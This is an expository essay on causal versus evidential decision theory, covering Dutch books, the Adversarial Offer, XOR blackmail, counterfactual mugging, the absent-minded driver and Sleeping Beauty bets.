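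A commenter doubted that this generalises. Suppose an agent would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged it, so that going right is bad news. A bet big enough to tempt the agent to go right would also give it an ordinary reason to do so, and going right would no longer suggest a cosmic ray. Demski answered with bets too small to change the agent's choice, worth about a millionth of a unit. These still produce a sure loss, but the loss shrinks as the option becomes less probable, so the argument fails when the agent is certain not to take the option.

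In a game nearly identical to the Adversarial Offer, the player says "zero" or "one", or leaves. If the predictor predicted the word, the player loses 1 and plays again. If not, the player wins 3 and the game ends. The agent always gives at least one of the words a 50% or better chance of winning, so under CDT playing is worth at least 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. Against a perfect predictor, an agent who follows CDT therefore plays forever and loses every round. Even after a thousand losses, CDT recommends playing again, because it does so whatever the agent believes about the next prediction.

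Causal decision theorists can also be made to lose money in the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which an experimenter wakes a sleeper once or twice, depending on a coin toss, and the sleeper can't remember any earlier waking. Philosophers disagree about whether the sleeper, on waking, should give heads a probability of ½ or ⅓. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) describes bets that guarantee a loss for causal theorists who answer ⅓. Christopher Hitchcock had already published such bets in 2004 for those who answer ½, so neither answer protects causal theorists.

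### Settling on the right beliefs

A causal theorist might blame the buyer's initial beliefs and require the buyer to deliberate until they reach an equilibrium. In the Adversarial Offer, the buyer ends up certain that they will buy a box and evenly divided between B1 and B2, because each box still looks worth at least 50 cents more than its price. They then pick one arbitrarily. If the seller can foresee the pick, the buyer loses 25 cents on average, and on Monday they still pay 20 cents to avoid the offer.

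If the seller can foresee that the buyer will be undecided, but not which box they will end up taking, the buyer may make a profit. But then the seller is no longer 75% reliable about this buyer, and the indecision has the same effect as tossing an unpredictable coin, which the case rules out. Strictly requiring ratifiability doesn't help either, because it forbids all three options. Someone who buys a box would rather have bought the other, and someone who buys nothing would rather have bought either. If the requirement is dropped when no option meets it, the buyer may keep the dollar but may also lose it.

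Equilibria do help with Psycho Insurance, another of Ahmed's cases, which Schwarz analyses in *A dutch book against CDT?*. An agent who presses a button loses $1 if a reliable predictor foresaw it and gains $1 otherwise. Not pressing is free. The agent may then bet that the prediction was right, winning 50 cents if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't. The bet looks attractive because the predictor is reliable, but an agent who presses and then bets loses 50 cents for certain.

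CDT recommends pressing only if the agent thinks the predictor probably foresaw it. Schwarz finds three apparent equilibria, which are deciding to press (worth −$0.50), deciding not to press (worth $0.50) and staying undecided (worth $0). His version of CDT selects the best equilibrium, so the agent doesn't press and avoids the loss. A version that permits every equilibrium may also permit pressing, though Schwarz doubts that deciding to press is really stable.

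His solution doesn't carry over to the Adversarial Offer, where the buyer has no better equilibrium to select. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the buyer could instead hold a range of probabilities, some on which B1 is probably empty and some on which B2 is, and judge each option by the least favourable one. Each box then looks like a bad purchase, so the buyer keeps the dollar on Tuesday and has no reason to pay on Monday. The same buyer still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that pays $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds. This is the only reply that avoids the loss and keeps dominance, but it requires the buyer to turn down both boxes while knowing that at least one is worth three times its price.

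### Whether anyone could make the offer

Another reply is that a rational agent never holds the beliefs that lead to the loss. Schwarz can say this about Psycho Insurance. An agent might start 70% confident that the predictor foresaw pressing, but they should not still be 70% confident when deliberation ends. In the Adversarial Offer, the loss does not depend on any particular belief, since CDT recommends buying whatever probabilities the buyer has for the seller's prediction.

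The causal theorist can instead deny that anybody could predict a CDT agent well enough. An unpredictable buyer loses nothing. But even a seller who fills one box at random is right half the time about someone who always buys, so she profits if she does even slightly better than guessing. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has its source code, she can predict it perfectly. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that this reply implies that no such program can follow CDT, a conclusion they find unsatisfactory.

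One could also reply that decision theories aren't meant for such cases, so the buyer's loss doesn't count against causal decision theory. This reply is awkward for causal theorists in particular, because Newcomb's problem, the standard example in favour of their theory, has the same kind of predictor.

### Blaming the series

Many causal theorists would accept that the buyer loses 20 cents and say that each choice was rational. Schwarz's *More troublesome sequential choices* discusses the two-day offer together with Gallow's three boxes, where the agent pays an assistant $60 to switch. His general defence, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, is close to Gallow's comparison with herders on a common pasture. At any moment an agent controls only their present choice, much as each person in a Prisoner's Dilemma controls only their own, and we don't call those two people irrational merely because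 both would have done better by cooperating.

Spencer agrees with this defence in some cases, and illustrates it with a variation on one of Ahmed's examples. The agent takes an opaque box, either alone or with a transparent box that holds $10. The opaque box holds $50 if a reliable predictor predicted that the agent would take it alone, and otherwise a debt of $50. The agent must then bet on whether the predictor was right, either risking $75 to win $25 if she was, or risking $25 to win $75 if she was not.

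| | Opaque box holds $50 | Opaque box holds a $50 debt |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only, bet she was right | 75 | −125 |
| Opaque box only, bet she was wrong | 25 | 25 |
| Both boxes, bet she was right | −15 | −15 |
| Both boxes, bet she was wrong | 135 | −65 |

Suppose the agent first thinks the opaque box is equally likely to hold money or a debt. They know they will later bet on the predictor being right, since she is very reliable. Taking the opaque box alone is then worth −$25 and taking both is worth −$15, so they take both and lose $15 for certain, when they could have been certain of gaining $25. Spencer shows that the earlier and later selves are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Whatever the later self does, the earlier self expects $10 more from taking both boxes, and whatever the earlier self did, the later self expects more from betting that the predictor was right. He thinks both choices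 are rational.

This defence doesn't work for his two rooms, where the earlier and later selves want the same thing. If they think A and B are equally likely to hold the $100, both value taking either box at 50, the envelope at 40 and Room 1 at 35. The two-day offer has the same structure. On both Monday and Tuesday, the buyer ranks refusing to pay and then buying a box above refusing and buying nothing, and ranks both above paying. The buyer pays on Monday only because they expect to pick the wrong box on Tuesday, and when Tuesday comes that expectation doesn't affect their choice.

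Nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday to justify the change. In Newcomb's problem, a causal theorist would commit in advance to taking L but later take M. The theorist can explain that the predictor made her guess in between, and no commitment after that could affect the boxes. Here the seller made her prediction before either choice.

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider changing CDT so that on Tuesday an agent follows the plan they would have committed to on Monday. This agent refuses to pay, because refusing and then buying nothing is certain to be better than paying. But the boxes are already full or empty on Monday, so the plan with the highest causal utility is to refuse and then buy a box. The agent avoids a certain loss of 20 cents but loses 25 cents on average. It is also unclear what the modified theory should recommend if the buyer's wife, who shares the buyer's bank account and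 beliefs, makes Monday's decision.

### What a sure loss proves

Causal theorists can also question whether a Dutch book shows that anybody is irrational. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that philosophers often use Dutch books to argue for maximising expected utility, and that it would be odd to accept such arguments there but reject them here. This reply has force only against people who accept expected utility because of Dutch books.

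Spencer's view is more favourable to causal theorists, since he doesn't think that a predictable loss over several choices is itself irrational. He doesn't blame the agent for taking the $35, because someone who knows that they will follow CDT in Room 2 does well to stay out. He thinks the mistake is the disposition to leave the envelope behind. On this view, causal theorists have to defend buying a box on Tuesday rather than paying the 20 cents on Monday, which is only a symptom.

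Causal theorists can reply that people who keep their dollar on Tuesday make a mistake every time, just like people who take L. Anyone who buys nothing has passed up at least one box that offered $3 for $1. If the seller predicted this correctly, both boxes were full, and buying either would have brought a profit of $2. Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, thinks the causal theorist's error is to suppose that agents see their own options from a special perspective, from which connections that any observer can see are irrelevant or invisible.

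The Adversarial Offer gives critics of CDT an argument that Newcomb's problem doesn't. If a thousand buyers follow CDT, about 750 of them find an empty box and 250 find $3, so the seller takes in $1,000 and pays out about $750. She can expect this profit whichever decision theory she accepts, and her customers could each have kept their dollar. I think this average loss is stronger evidence against CDT than the sure loss of 20 cents, because it doesn't depend on how to judge a series of choices. The sure loss is also a weaker argument for evidentialists to use, because they face problems with several stages in which they will pay to avoid learning something.

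## How evidential decision theorists pay not to know

An evidentialist will pay to stay ignorant even in Newcomb's problem. Gallow shows this by adding an orphan, Oliver, to the game with boxes L and M. The contestant plays only for Oliver's benefit and cannot see into the boxes. Oliver can, and he may give advice as long as he doesn't say what he sees. He asks for M whatever he sees, because M always holds $10 more. An evidentialist contestant takes L anyway, because V(L) is 90 and V(M) is 20.

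The producers then offer to let Oliver say what the boxes hold. The contestant would take M after either report, and knows this in advance. Taking M has a news value of 20, so letting Oliver speak is worth 20, while keeping him quiet and taking L is worth 90. The producers threaten to take $60 from Oliver if the contestant keeps him quiet. Keeping him quiet is then worth 90 − 60 = 30, which is still more than 20, so the evidentialist gives up $60 of the child's money to avoid hearing him. Any penalty below $70 would have the same result.

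The sums are larger with the usual Newcomb stakes of $1,000,000 and $1,000. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells supposes that the predictor is right 90% of the time, so an evidentialist values the opaque box alone at $900,000 and both boxes at $101,000. An evidentialist who could look into the opaque box for free would pay up to $799,000 not to. This conflicts with a theorem, published by the statistician I. J. Good in 1967, that it is always rational to gather more evidence before a decision if doing so costs next to nothing.

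The payment leaves Oliver no poorer than a causal theorist would have left him. He gets $30 on average from contestants who keep him quiet, even after the penalty, and $20 from contestants who take M. The choice to keep him quiet looks wrong because the contestant refuses information that they know is accurate and that they know would lead them to agree with Oliver.

### Desire Reflection

Arntzenius turned this complaint into a principle, Desire Reflection. How desirable an option is to an agent now must equal the agent's present expectation of how desirable it will be later:

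Des₁(X) = E₁(Des₂(X))

The principle allows for changes of taste, so someone may like bananas today and know that they will like oranges tomorrow. But it forbids them to want a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning they will want an orange for that lunch. Arntzenius relies only on a weak form of the principle, on which an agent's present desires must not differ from the desires they expect to have later merely because they will have learned something. He supports it with the case of a friend who shares your beliefs and desires, learns something he is not allowed to tell you, and advises you what to do. You should surely take his advice, and your better-informed future self is in the same position as the friend.

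EDT breaks the weak form in Oliver's case. Let p be the contestant's probability that the predictor foresaw L. After Oliver's report, L will be worth 100 or nothing and M will be worth 110 or 10, so their expected later values are 100p and 100p + 10. The evidentialist's present values are 90 and 20. The present and expected later values of L match only if p is 0.9, and those of M match only if p is 0.1. Rescaling the later desires wouldn't help, because the contestant prefers L now and is certain to prefer M later.

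Under CDT, the present values are 100p and 100p + 10, exactly the expected later ones. The general proof is short. Let I range over the things the agent might learn. The average of the later utilities, weighted by how likely each finding is, comes to

Σ P(I) × Σ P(K | I) × (payoff of X in K) = Σ P(K) × (payoff of X in K) = U(X)

because an agent's expected later probability for a state equals the present one. The proof assumes that an option and a state together fix the outcome. If they fix only the chances of various outcomes, it still works for information about the world up to the moment of choice, but not for information about how things will turn out.

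An evidentialist can reply that the principle already presupposes the causal way of weighting. In *Desire Reflection*, Schwarz argues that the corresponding principle about belief entails a conditional version: supposing that you will later value X at some number, you should value it at that number now. EDT satisfies this, since an evidentialist who supposes that Oliver will report L values that box at 100, as they will after the report. The evidentialist then weights the two reports by their probability given L, which yields 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90, whereas Arntzenius weights them by their present probability. This difference in weighting is the original dispute between V and U, which can't be settled by algebra, so the case against EDT rests on examples such as the friend and Oliver.

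CDT can also lead to regret. In Arntzenius's version of the psychopath button, Johnny gains 10 by pressing if he is not a psychopath, loses 100 if he is, and gets nothing if he refrains. He thinks he is 1% likely to be a psychopath, 90% likely given that he presses, and certainly not one given that he refrains. U(press) is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, so he decides to press. Once he is sure that he will, U(press) falls to 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 100 = −89, and he regrets the decision. Desire Reflection still holds because it concerns the average over everything he might learn. Johnny's probabilities are consistent only if he first thought himself 1/90 likely to press, and 1/90 × (−89) + 89/90 × 10 is 8.9, the original U(press). But following CDT leads him to learn that he will press, the one piece of news that makes him regret his decision. CDT therefore violates the stronger condition that bans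 all foreseeable regret.

### The Yankees and the Red Sox

Evidentialists ask causal theorists, who leave Newcomb's problem with less money, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Arntzenius answers with a case in which the evidentialist seems to end up poorer. The Yankees win 90% of their baseball games against the Red Sox, and Mary must bet on one of the teams before each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before she chooses, a perfect predictor of her choices and the results tells her whether she will win her bet.

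| | Predictor announces a win | Predictor announces a loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bet on the Yankees | $1 (90% of games) | −$2 (10% of games) | $0.70 |
| Always bet on the Red Sox | $2 (10% of games) | −$1 (90% of games) | −$0.70 |

If the predictor announces a win, V is 2 for the Red Sox and 1 for the Yankees, and if he announces a loss, V is −1 for the Red Sox and −2 for the Yankees. Mary follows EDT, so she always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents a game. A causal theorist who treats the results of the games as the states, and has no opinion about which bet they will choose, ignores the announcements and gains an average of 70 cents a game.

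In *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, Ahmed and Price (2011) argue that the example is subtly incoherent, drawing on Michael Dummett's account of when someone can coherently believe that present acts affect the past. They also argue that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of acts. Wells accepts that the example fails and explains the problem with averages in terms of what Mary knows. Before the announcement, she expects to do worse by betting on the Red Sox, but EDT doesn't yet recommend that bet. After the announcement, EDT does recommend it, but among people who have heard the same announcement, those who bet on the Red Sox do better by $1.

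Newcomb's problem has the same pattern. M pays $10 more than L in each column of the first table of payoffs, but people who take L are usually in the richer column. Here the evidentialist compares averages across the columns and the causal theorist compares payoffs within one, whereas each does the reverse with the baseball bets. Both can explain the difference. The evidentialist's reason is that Mary knows which column she is in and the contestant doesn't. The causal theorist's reason is that the contestant has no influence over which column is the actual one, but Mary's choice helps to settle whether she wins her bet, so under CDT the columns in her table are not states.

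Wells adds that a causal theorist who knows they follow CDT won't always bet on the Yankees. Let y be the probability that the Yankees win. The causal utility of betting on them is 3y − 2, and that of betting on the Red Sox is 2 − 3y, so the Yankees are the better bet only if y is above 2/3. If the predictor announces that the agent will lose, the Yankees win exactly when the agent bets against them. An agent who is confident that they will bet on the Yankees must then think the Yankees will lose, which makes the Red Sox the better bet. An agent who is confident that they will bet on the Red Sox has the opposite problem, so the case is like Death in Damascus. If the agent can pay a small fee before the season to silence the predictor, both the evidentialist and the causal theorist will pay it. The proof that CDT satisfies Desire Reflection doesn't rule this out, because the announcement is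 news about how the bet will turn out.

### A case with equal opportunities

Wells therefore designed a problem in which the causal theorist's advice is stable and a fair coin gives everyone the same chances. A distributor puts a $6,000 cheque in a box if the coin lands heads, or an invoice for $4,000 if it lands tails. The agent can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000. Ordinarily nobody would buy it, since paying doesn't change what is in it.

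A predictor then guesses whether the agent will buy, and sets a light according to her guess and the contents of the box.

| | Box holds the cheque | Box holds the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor foresaw buying | Light on half the time | Light always off |
| Predictor foresaw taking it for free | Light always on | Light on half the time |

The agent may look at the light for free before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

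Suppose that the predictor is never wrong and that the light is on. Someone who buys the box can infer that it holds the cheque, because the light would be off if it held the invoice. Buying is therefore worth 6,000 − 3,000 = 3,000. For someone who takes the box for free, the cheque is twice as likely as the invoice, so V is 2/3 × 6,000 − 1/3 × 4,000, or about 2,667. If the light is off, someone who takes the box for free can infer that it holds the invoice, so taking it is worth −4,000. Someone who buys it has a one-third chance of the cheque, so buying is worth 1/3 × 3,000 − 2/3 × 7,000, or about −3,667. In both cases, EDT favours paying $3,000 for a box that could be had for free.

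Before the agent looks, neither choice is evidence about the coin, so buying is worth −2,000 and taking the box for free is worth 1,000. An evidentialist who foresees that they will buy after seeing the light therefore values looking at −2,000. They pay the fee to avoid looking, because paying it and then taking the free box is worth 1,000 − 2,000 = −1,000. Causal theorists look, take the box for free whatever the light shows, and make $1,000 on average. Wells shows that the verdicts are the same if the predictor is right 99% of the time.

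An evidentialist can blame the loss on being unable to commit. Someone who could write "look, then take the box for free" on a card and have an assistant carry it out would lose nothing. Wells replies that causal theorists in this problem can't commit either, and they still do well. This is a good reply, but causal theorists can't use it if they blame the $60 loss in the three-box problem on being unable to commit.

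Ahmed's reply, *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), argues that Wells has not described any one decision problem in which his claim is true. Ahmed finds four problems in the example and argues that evidentialists do at least as well as causal theorists in each. Weatherson, in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024), takes the main complaint to be that the two agents are not in equivalent situations when they decide whether to pay. One expects to follow EDT at the second stage and the other expects to follow CDT, so they have different evidence about what will happen. Weatherson thinks this complaint proves too much, because in Newcomb's problem, too, the causal theorist expects an empty box and the evidentialist a full one. If such differences make a comparison unfair, evidentialists can't use Newcomb's problem to show that their theory pays better.

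### The letter about termites

A predictor can also profit directly from evidentialists. Levinstein and Soares describe this case, now known as XOR blackmail, in their paper on Death in Damascus. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay him $1,000 if he wrote to her. He sends a letter only if exactly one of two things holds: the house is sound and she will pay, or the house has termites and she won't. The letter explains this rule and asks for the money. (In logic, "XOR" means that exactly one of two claims is true.)

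Suppose the letter arrives. If she pays, the house must be sound, so V(pay) is −1,000. If she refuses, it must have termites, so V(refuse) is −1,000,000. Under EDT she therefore pays, although her choice has no effect on whether the house has termites. Under CDT she refuses, because paying makes her $1,000 poorer either way.

Suppose that 10,000 homeowners would pay and 10,000 would refuse, and that 1% of each group have termites. The predictor writes to the 9,900 payers whose houses are sound and collects $9.9 million. He also writes to the 100 refusers who have termites and collects nothing from them. Both groups suffer the same termite damage, so payers lose $990 more on average than refusers. Before any letter comes, an evidentialist who knew that she would pay would spend up to $990 to have her post destroyed unread.

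The opportunities are as equal here as in Wells's case, because whether a house has termites doesn't depend on its owner's disposition. An evidentialist can still reply, as with the baseball bets, that the right population is the people who have received a letter. Among them, the payers have lost $1,000 each and the refusers $1,000,000 each. But the payers are better off only because the predictor writes to payers whose houses have no termites and to refusers whose houses do.

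The tickle defence may help the homeowner if she knows herself well enough. If she were certain that she would pay, she could infer from the letter that her house was sound, and would then have no reason to pay. So she can be certain in advance only that she will refuse, and she can then infer from the letter that she has termites, which paying $1,000 won't remove. If she is still undecided when she opens the letter, her choice will be evidence about the house, and the defence fails.

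### What wealth can test

Wells also states the taunt more carefully, as the argument that evidentialists become richer in Newcomb's problem and that the best explanation is that their theory gives better advice. Arguing instead that taking one box has the higher expected return would not work, because "expected return" here just means V, and causal theorists deny that V should guide the choice.

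Causal theorists have another explanation, that people who take L usually had more money available to them. Wells compares them with people in a case where an observer puts $1 million in the opaque box if he judges that they have blue eyes. If blue-eyed people tend to take one box and everyone else takes both, those who take one box will be richer, but only because of their eye color. Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, adds that first-class passengers are richer than economy passengers, but that this is no reason to buy a first-class ticket.

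Ahmed grants that taking both boxes is best given what they contain, but thinks this "looks beside the point". He says the evidence is overwhelming that people who attend to what would have happened otherwise do worse than people who ignore it. He has also used the cases that Harry Frankfurt devised for debates about free will to question whether causal theorists can appeal to missing opportunities. In these cases, someone stands ready to intervene if a person is about to choose differently, but never needs to. Ahmed argues that a causal theorist who explains the difference in wealth by opportunities has to say that certain opportunities are available in Frankfurt's cases too.

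Evidentialists who treat wealth as overwhelming evidence for a decision theory have trouble with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Someone who sees the contents before choosing takes both boxes whether they follow EDT or CDT, and almost always finds the larger prize missing. The people who get rich are those who would leave the smaller prize behind even though they can see it. Ahmed replies that an option is foreseeably worse only if it is worse on the evidence the agent has when choosing, and an agent who can see an empty box can't foresee getting a million from it. Schwarz objects that this amounts to judging theories by their expected payoff, calculated with ordinary conditional probabilities given the agent's evidence, and therefore by whether they agree with EDT.

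Weatherson has a case that avoids Ahmed's complaint about Wells. A fair coin lands, and the chooser sees it but the demon doesn't. The chooser says "Up" or "Down", and the demon, who wants to be right, guesses how the coin landed. The demon has already predicted, almost perfectly, what the chooser would say after heads and after tails. The chooser's payoffs are:

| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
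|---|---|---|
| Heads, chooser says "Up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, chooser says "Down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, chooser says "Up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, chooser says "Down" | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone says "Up". After tails, the result depends on what the demon predicted. If he predicted "Up" after tails, he learns nothing from hearing "Up", so he tosses a coin of his own and the chooser gets 34 on average. If the chooser says "Down" instead, the demon also tosses a coin, and the chooser gets 22 on average. If he predicted "Down" after tails, he takes "Up" to mean heads and "Down" to mean tails, so "Up" pays 40 and "Down" pays 44.

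Evidentialists compare 34 with 44 and choose "Down", so they get 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. Causal theories disagree about this case, and Weatherson uses Gallow's, which ranks options by the sum of their two values. "Up" totals 74 and "Down" 66, so a chooser who follows Gallow's theory always says "Up" and the demon can only toss his coin. The four payoffs of 40, 400, 40 and 28 are then equally likely, with an average of 127. The two choosers differ only when the coin lands tails, and they have the same evidence at that point.

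Weatherson does not conclude that EDT is false. If we replace the 400 with a smaller positive number x, neither theory changes its advice, but the average for Gallow's theory becomes (108 + x)/4, which is below EDT's 42 whenever x is under 60. Which theory makes people richer on average therefore depends on a payoff that neither theory uses in the one choice on which they differ. He takes this to show that evidentialists can't coherently argue from wealth, though he leaves open whether someone who judges whole strategies from the outset could do so.

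To count wealth, we need to decide which people faced the same choice. Ahmed groups people who have the same information. Schwarz groups people for whom everything outside their control is the same, including what the boxes contain, and within those groups people who take M do better every time. He admits he has no argument for his method that an evidentialist would have to accept, and he thinks Ahmed has none either. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has a causal theorist propose that the mark of rationality is the wealth an agent creates over the long run, not the wealth they end up with. People who take M meet this standard, because they create $10 more than they would have by taking L. But to say how much wealth a choice created, we have to say what the agent would have had otherwise, which evidentialists consider irrelevant to the choice.

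## Counterfactual mugging, the absent-minded driver and keeping to a plan

Causal and evidential theorists can each point to problems in which the other side's followers end up poorer. Both sides do badly in *Counterfactual Mugging*, a problem Vladimir Nesov posted on LessWrong in 2009. Omega, a predictor who never errs or lies, tells you it tossed a fair coin that landed tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails. You had never heard of this arrangement, and you will never meet Omega again.

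| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who would pay on tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Someone who would refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, a plan to pay is worth ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = 4,950, and a plan to refuse is worth 0. Once you know that the coin landed tails, CDT and EDT both advise you to keep your money, as LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* notes. Under CDT, the only effect of paying is that you lose $100. Under EDT, a decision to pay can be excellent evidence that heads *would* have brought $10,000, but you already know that the coin landed tails and you won't receive that money, so V is −100 for paying and 0 for refusing.

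People disagree about whether refusing is a mistake. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that you should pay if Omega makes such offers repeatedly, but then paying improves your prospects in the next round, which also counts as a reason to pay under CDT. A commenter on Nesov's post gave a more realistic one-off version. A company has two tickets left for a $10,000 prize, at $100 each. You are out when the salesman calls, so your friend Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Many people would pay Bob back, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But paying Bob back also protects your friendship, and that reason doesn't apply to Omega.

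### Three ways to treat a plan

Dynamic consistency requires an agent to carry out the plan it judged best beforehand. The requirement doesn't apply to agents whose tastes change, a case the economist Robert Strotz studied in the 1950s, or to agents who expect to become irrational. It still applies when an agent has only learned something new, because a plan specifies what to do after each thing the agent might learn.

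In most problems, the condition costs nothing. Let I range over the things the agent might learn. The value of a plan is then

Σ P(I) × (expected payoff after I, if the agent follows the plan)

If the payoff after each I depends only on what the agent does after that I, an agent who makes the best choice each time also follows the best plan. In Nesov's counterfactual mugging, the payoff after heads depends on what you would do after tails. Refusing to pay on tails raises the tails term of the expected payoff by $50 and lowers the heads term by $5,000.

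Economists and philosophers, including Peter Hammond and Edward McClennen, distinguish three kinds of agent by how they treat plans. Suppose you hear about the game before the toss, and Omega makes its prediction after the toss. For $50, a lawyer will draw up a contract that costs you $1,000 if you refuse to pay Omega.

- A *myopic* chooser adopts the plan that looks best and takes its first step without asking whether they will keep to it. They plan to pay, so they skip the contract, but they refuse when the time comes.
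- A *sophisticated* chooser predicts their own later choices and considers only plans that they would carry out. They foresee that they would refuse, so they buy the contract.
- A *resolute* chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out because they adopted it.

| | Buys the contract | Pays on tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | No | No | $0 |
| Sophisticated | Yes | Yes | $4,900 |
| Resolute | No | Yes | $4,950 |

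The buyer who pays 20 cents on Monday to avoid Tuesday's boxes and the evidentialist who pays to keep Oliver quiet are both sophisticated choosers. Sophisticated choosers always do what they planned, because they never adopt a plan that they expect to abandon. They are dynamically consistent if "the best plan" means the best of the plans they would carry out. If it means the best of all the plans open to them, only the resolute chooser is dynamically consistent. Dynamic consistency conflicts with CDT and EDT only on this stronger reading.

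### The driver who cannot tell two exits apart

An agent can also abandon a plan without learning anything unexpected. In a case that the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997, a man in a bar is planning his drive home. The road has two exits. The first leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he drives past both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and at the second he won't remember whether he passed the first, so he can't plan to do different things at them.

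If he must plan either to exit or to continue, exiting gives him 0 and continuing gives him 1, so he plans to continue. When he reaches an exit, he may think it equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting then looks worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, so he wants to change his plan. He knew all along that he would reach an exit, and Battigalli (1997) points out that his preferences haven't changed either, unlike those of the people in Strotz's cases.

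The driver can do better by randomising. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. He could roll a die at each exit and leave the road on a 1 or a 2.

Whether he still endorses this plan at an exit depends on his beliefs about where he is and his decision theory. Over many trips, he reaches the first exit every time and the second in a fraction p of them. If he weights each exit by how often he visits it, the probability that he is at the first is 1/(1 + p), which is 3/5 when p is 2/3. A causal theorist treats what he does at the other exit as outside his present control. Exiting now is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. Continuing from the first exit gives him an expected 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2, and continuing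 from the second gives him 1, so continuing now is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5. The two choices are worth the same, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

This match is not a coincidence. For any p,

value of continuing − value of exiting = (4 − 6p)/(1 + p)

and 4 − 6p is the slope of 4p − 3p², the value of the plan. At the best plan the slope is zero, so the causal theorist is indifferent there. He prefers continuing whenever p is lower and exiting whenever it is higher, so 2/3 is the only equilibrium. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, prove that every finite game of this kind has at least one such equilibrium.

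An equilibrium need not be the best plan, though. Suppose someone wakes on two days in identical rooms, with no memory of the other day, and can press a button each time. Pressing on both days pays 10, pressing on neither pays 1, and pressing on only one pays nothing. A causal theorist who is confident that they won't press on the other day should not press now, and so ends up with 1.

An evidentialist presses the button, because pressing now is evidence of pressing on the other day. At the exits, the same reasoning leads the evidentialist astray. With the same beliefs about where he is, he treats any value of p that he chooses as the one he uses at both exits, and so

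V(p) = [(4p − 3p²) + p(4 − 3p)]/(1 + p)

The first term in the brackets is for being at the first exit, and the second term is for being at the second. V(p) is highest at p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53, but a plan to continue with that probability is worth only about 1.28. The driver counts a trip twice if it reaches the second exit, once for each exit visited, and also credits his present choice with the result at both exits. If he gave each trip its original probability, however many exits it included, V(p) would be 4p − 3p² and he would choose p = 2/3.

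### Which beliefs go with which theory

The same double counting occurs in the Sleeping Beauty problem, where Beauty wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. On waking, halfers keep the probability of heads at its original ½. Thirders weight each result of the toss by the number of wakings it leads to, as the driver weights the exits by visits. Briggs (2009) argues in "Putting a Value on Beauty", a chapter of *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, that causal theorists should be thirders and evidentialists should be halfers.

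For each result of the toss, let c be its probability before Beauty falls asleep, n the number of times she wakes if it occurs, and x what a bet pays each time she accepts it. A plan to accept at every waking is worth Σ c × n × x. The theories differ in how many times they multiply by n when Beauty evaluates the bet on waking.

| | Causal theorist | Evidentialist |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer | Σ c × x | Σ c × n × x |
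| Thirder | Σ c × n × x | Σ c × n² × x |

A causal thirder includes the number of wakings, n, in the probabilities, while an evidential halfer includes it in the payoffs, because accepting a bet now is evidence of accepting it at every waking. Both therefore accept exactly the bets they would have planned to accept. Briggs proves that nobody can make a Dutch book against agents who bet this way.

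The other two combinations are exploitable. Hitchcock's *Beauty and the Bets* (2004) gives the bets against causal halfers, and Briggs added a set against evidential thirders.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Hitchcock's bet on Sunday | −15 | 15 |
| Hitchcock's bet at each waking | 10 | −10 |
| **Total** | −5 | −5 |
| Briggs's bet on Sunday | 15 | −15 |
| Briggs's bet at each waking | −20 | 5 |
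| **Total** | −5 | −5 |

A causal halfer values Hitchcock's second bet at ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0, so she accepts it if a tiny bonus is added. An evidential halfer counts the loss on tails twice, values the bet at ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −5, and refuses. An evidential thirder values Briggs's second bet at ⅓ × (−20) + ⅔ × 10 = 0, so she also accepts it if a tiny bonus is added.

These bets count as Dutch books only if the bookmaker doesn't exploit information that Beauty lacks, so Hitchcock's bookmaker takes the same drug and wakes whenever she does. Joseph Halpern proposed a book against thirders that fails this test, because the bookmaker must offer the second bet only on Monday. If Beauty knew this, she could infer from the offer that it was Monday, and would then give heads a probability of ½ and refuse the bet.

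Briggs's result also requires halfers to keep their answer of ½ after learning that it is Monday, a position known as double halving. Halfers who follow David Lewis raise their answer to ⅔ instead, and Kai Draper and Joel Pust found a Dutch book that exploits the change.

The proof assumes that accepting a bet gives no evidence about what it will pay, which excludes the Adversarial Offer and similar cases. It also assumes that bets have no side effects and that Beauty has the same information at every waking. Any sound Dutch book against causal thirders, such as the one from 2020, must violate one of these assumptions.

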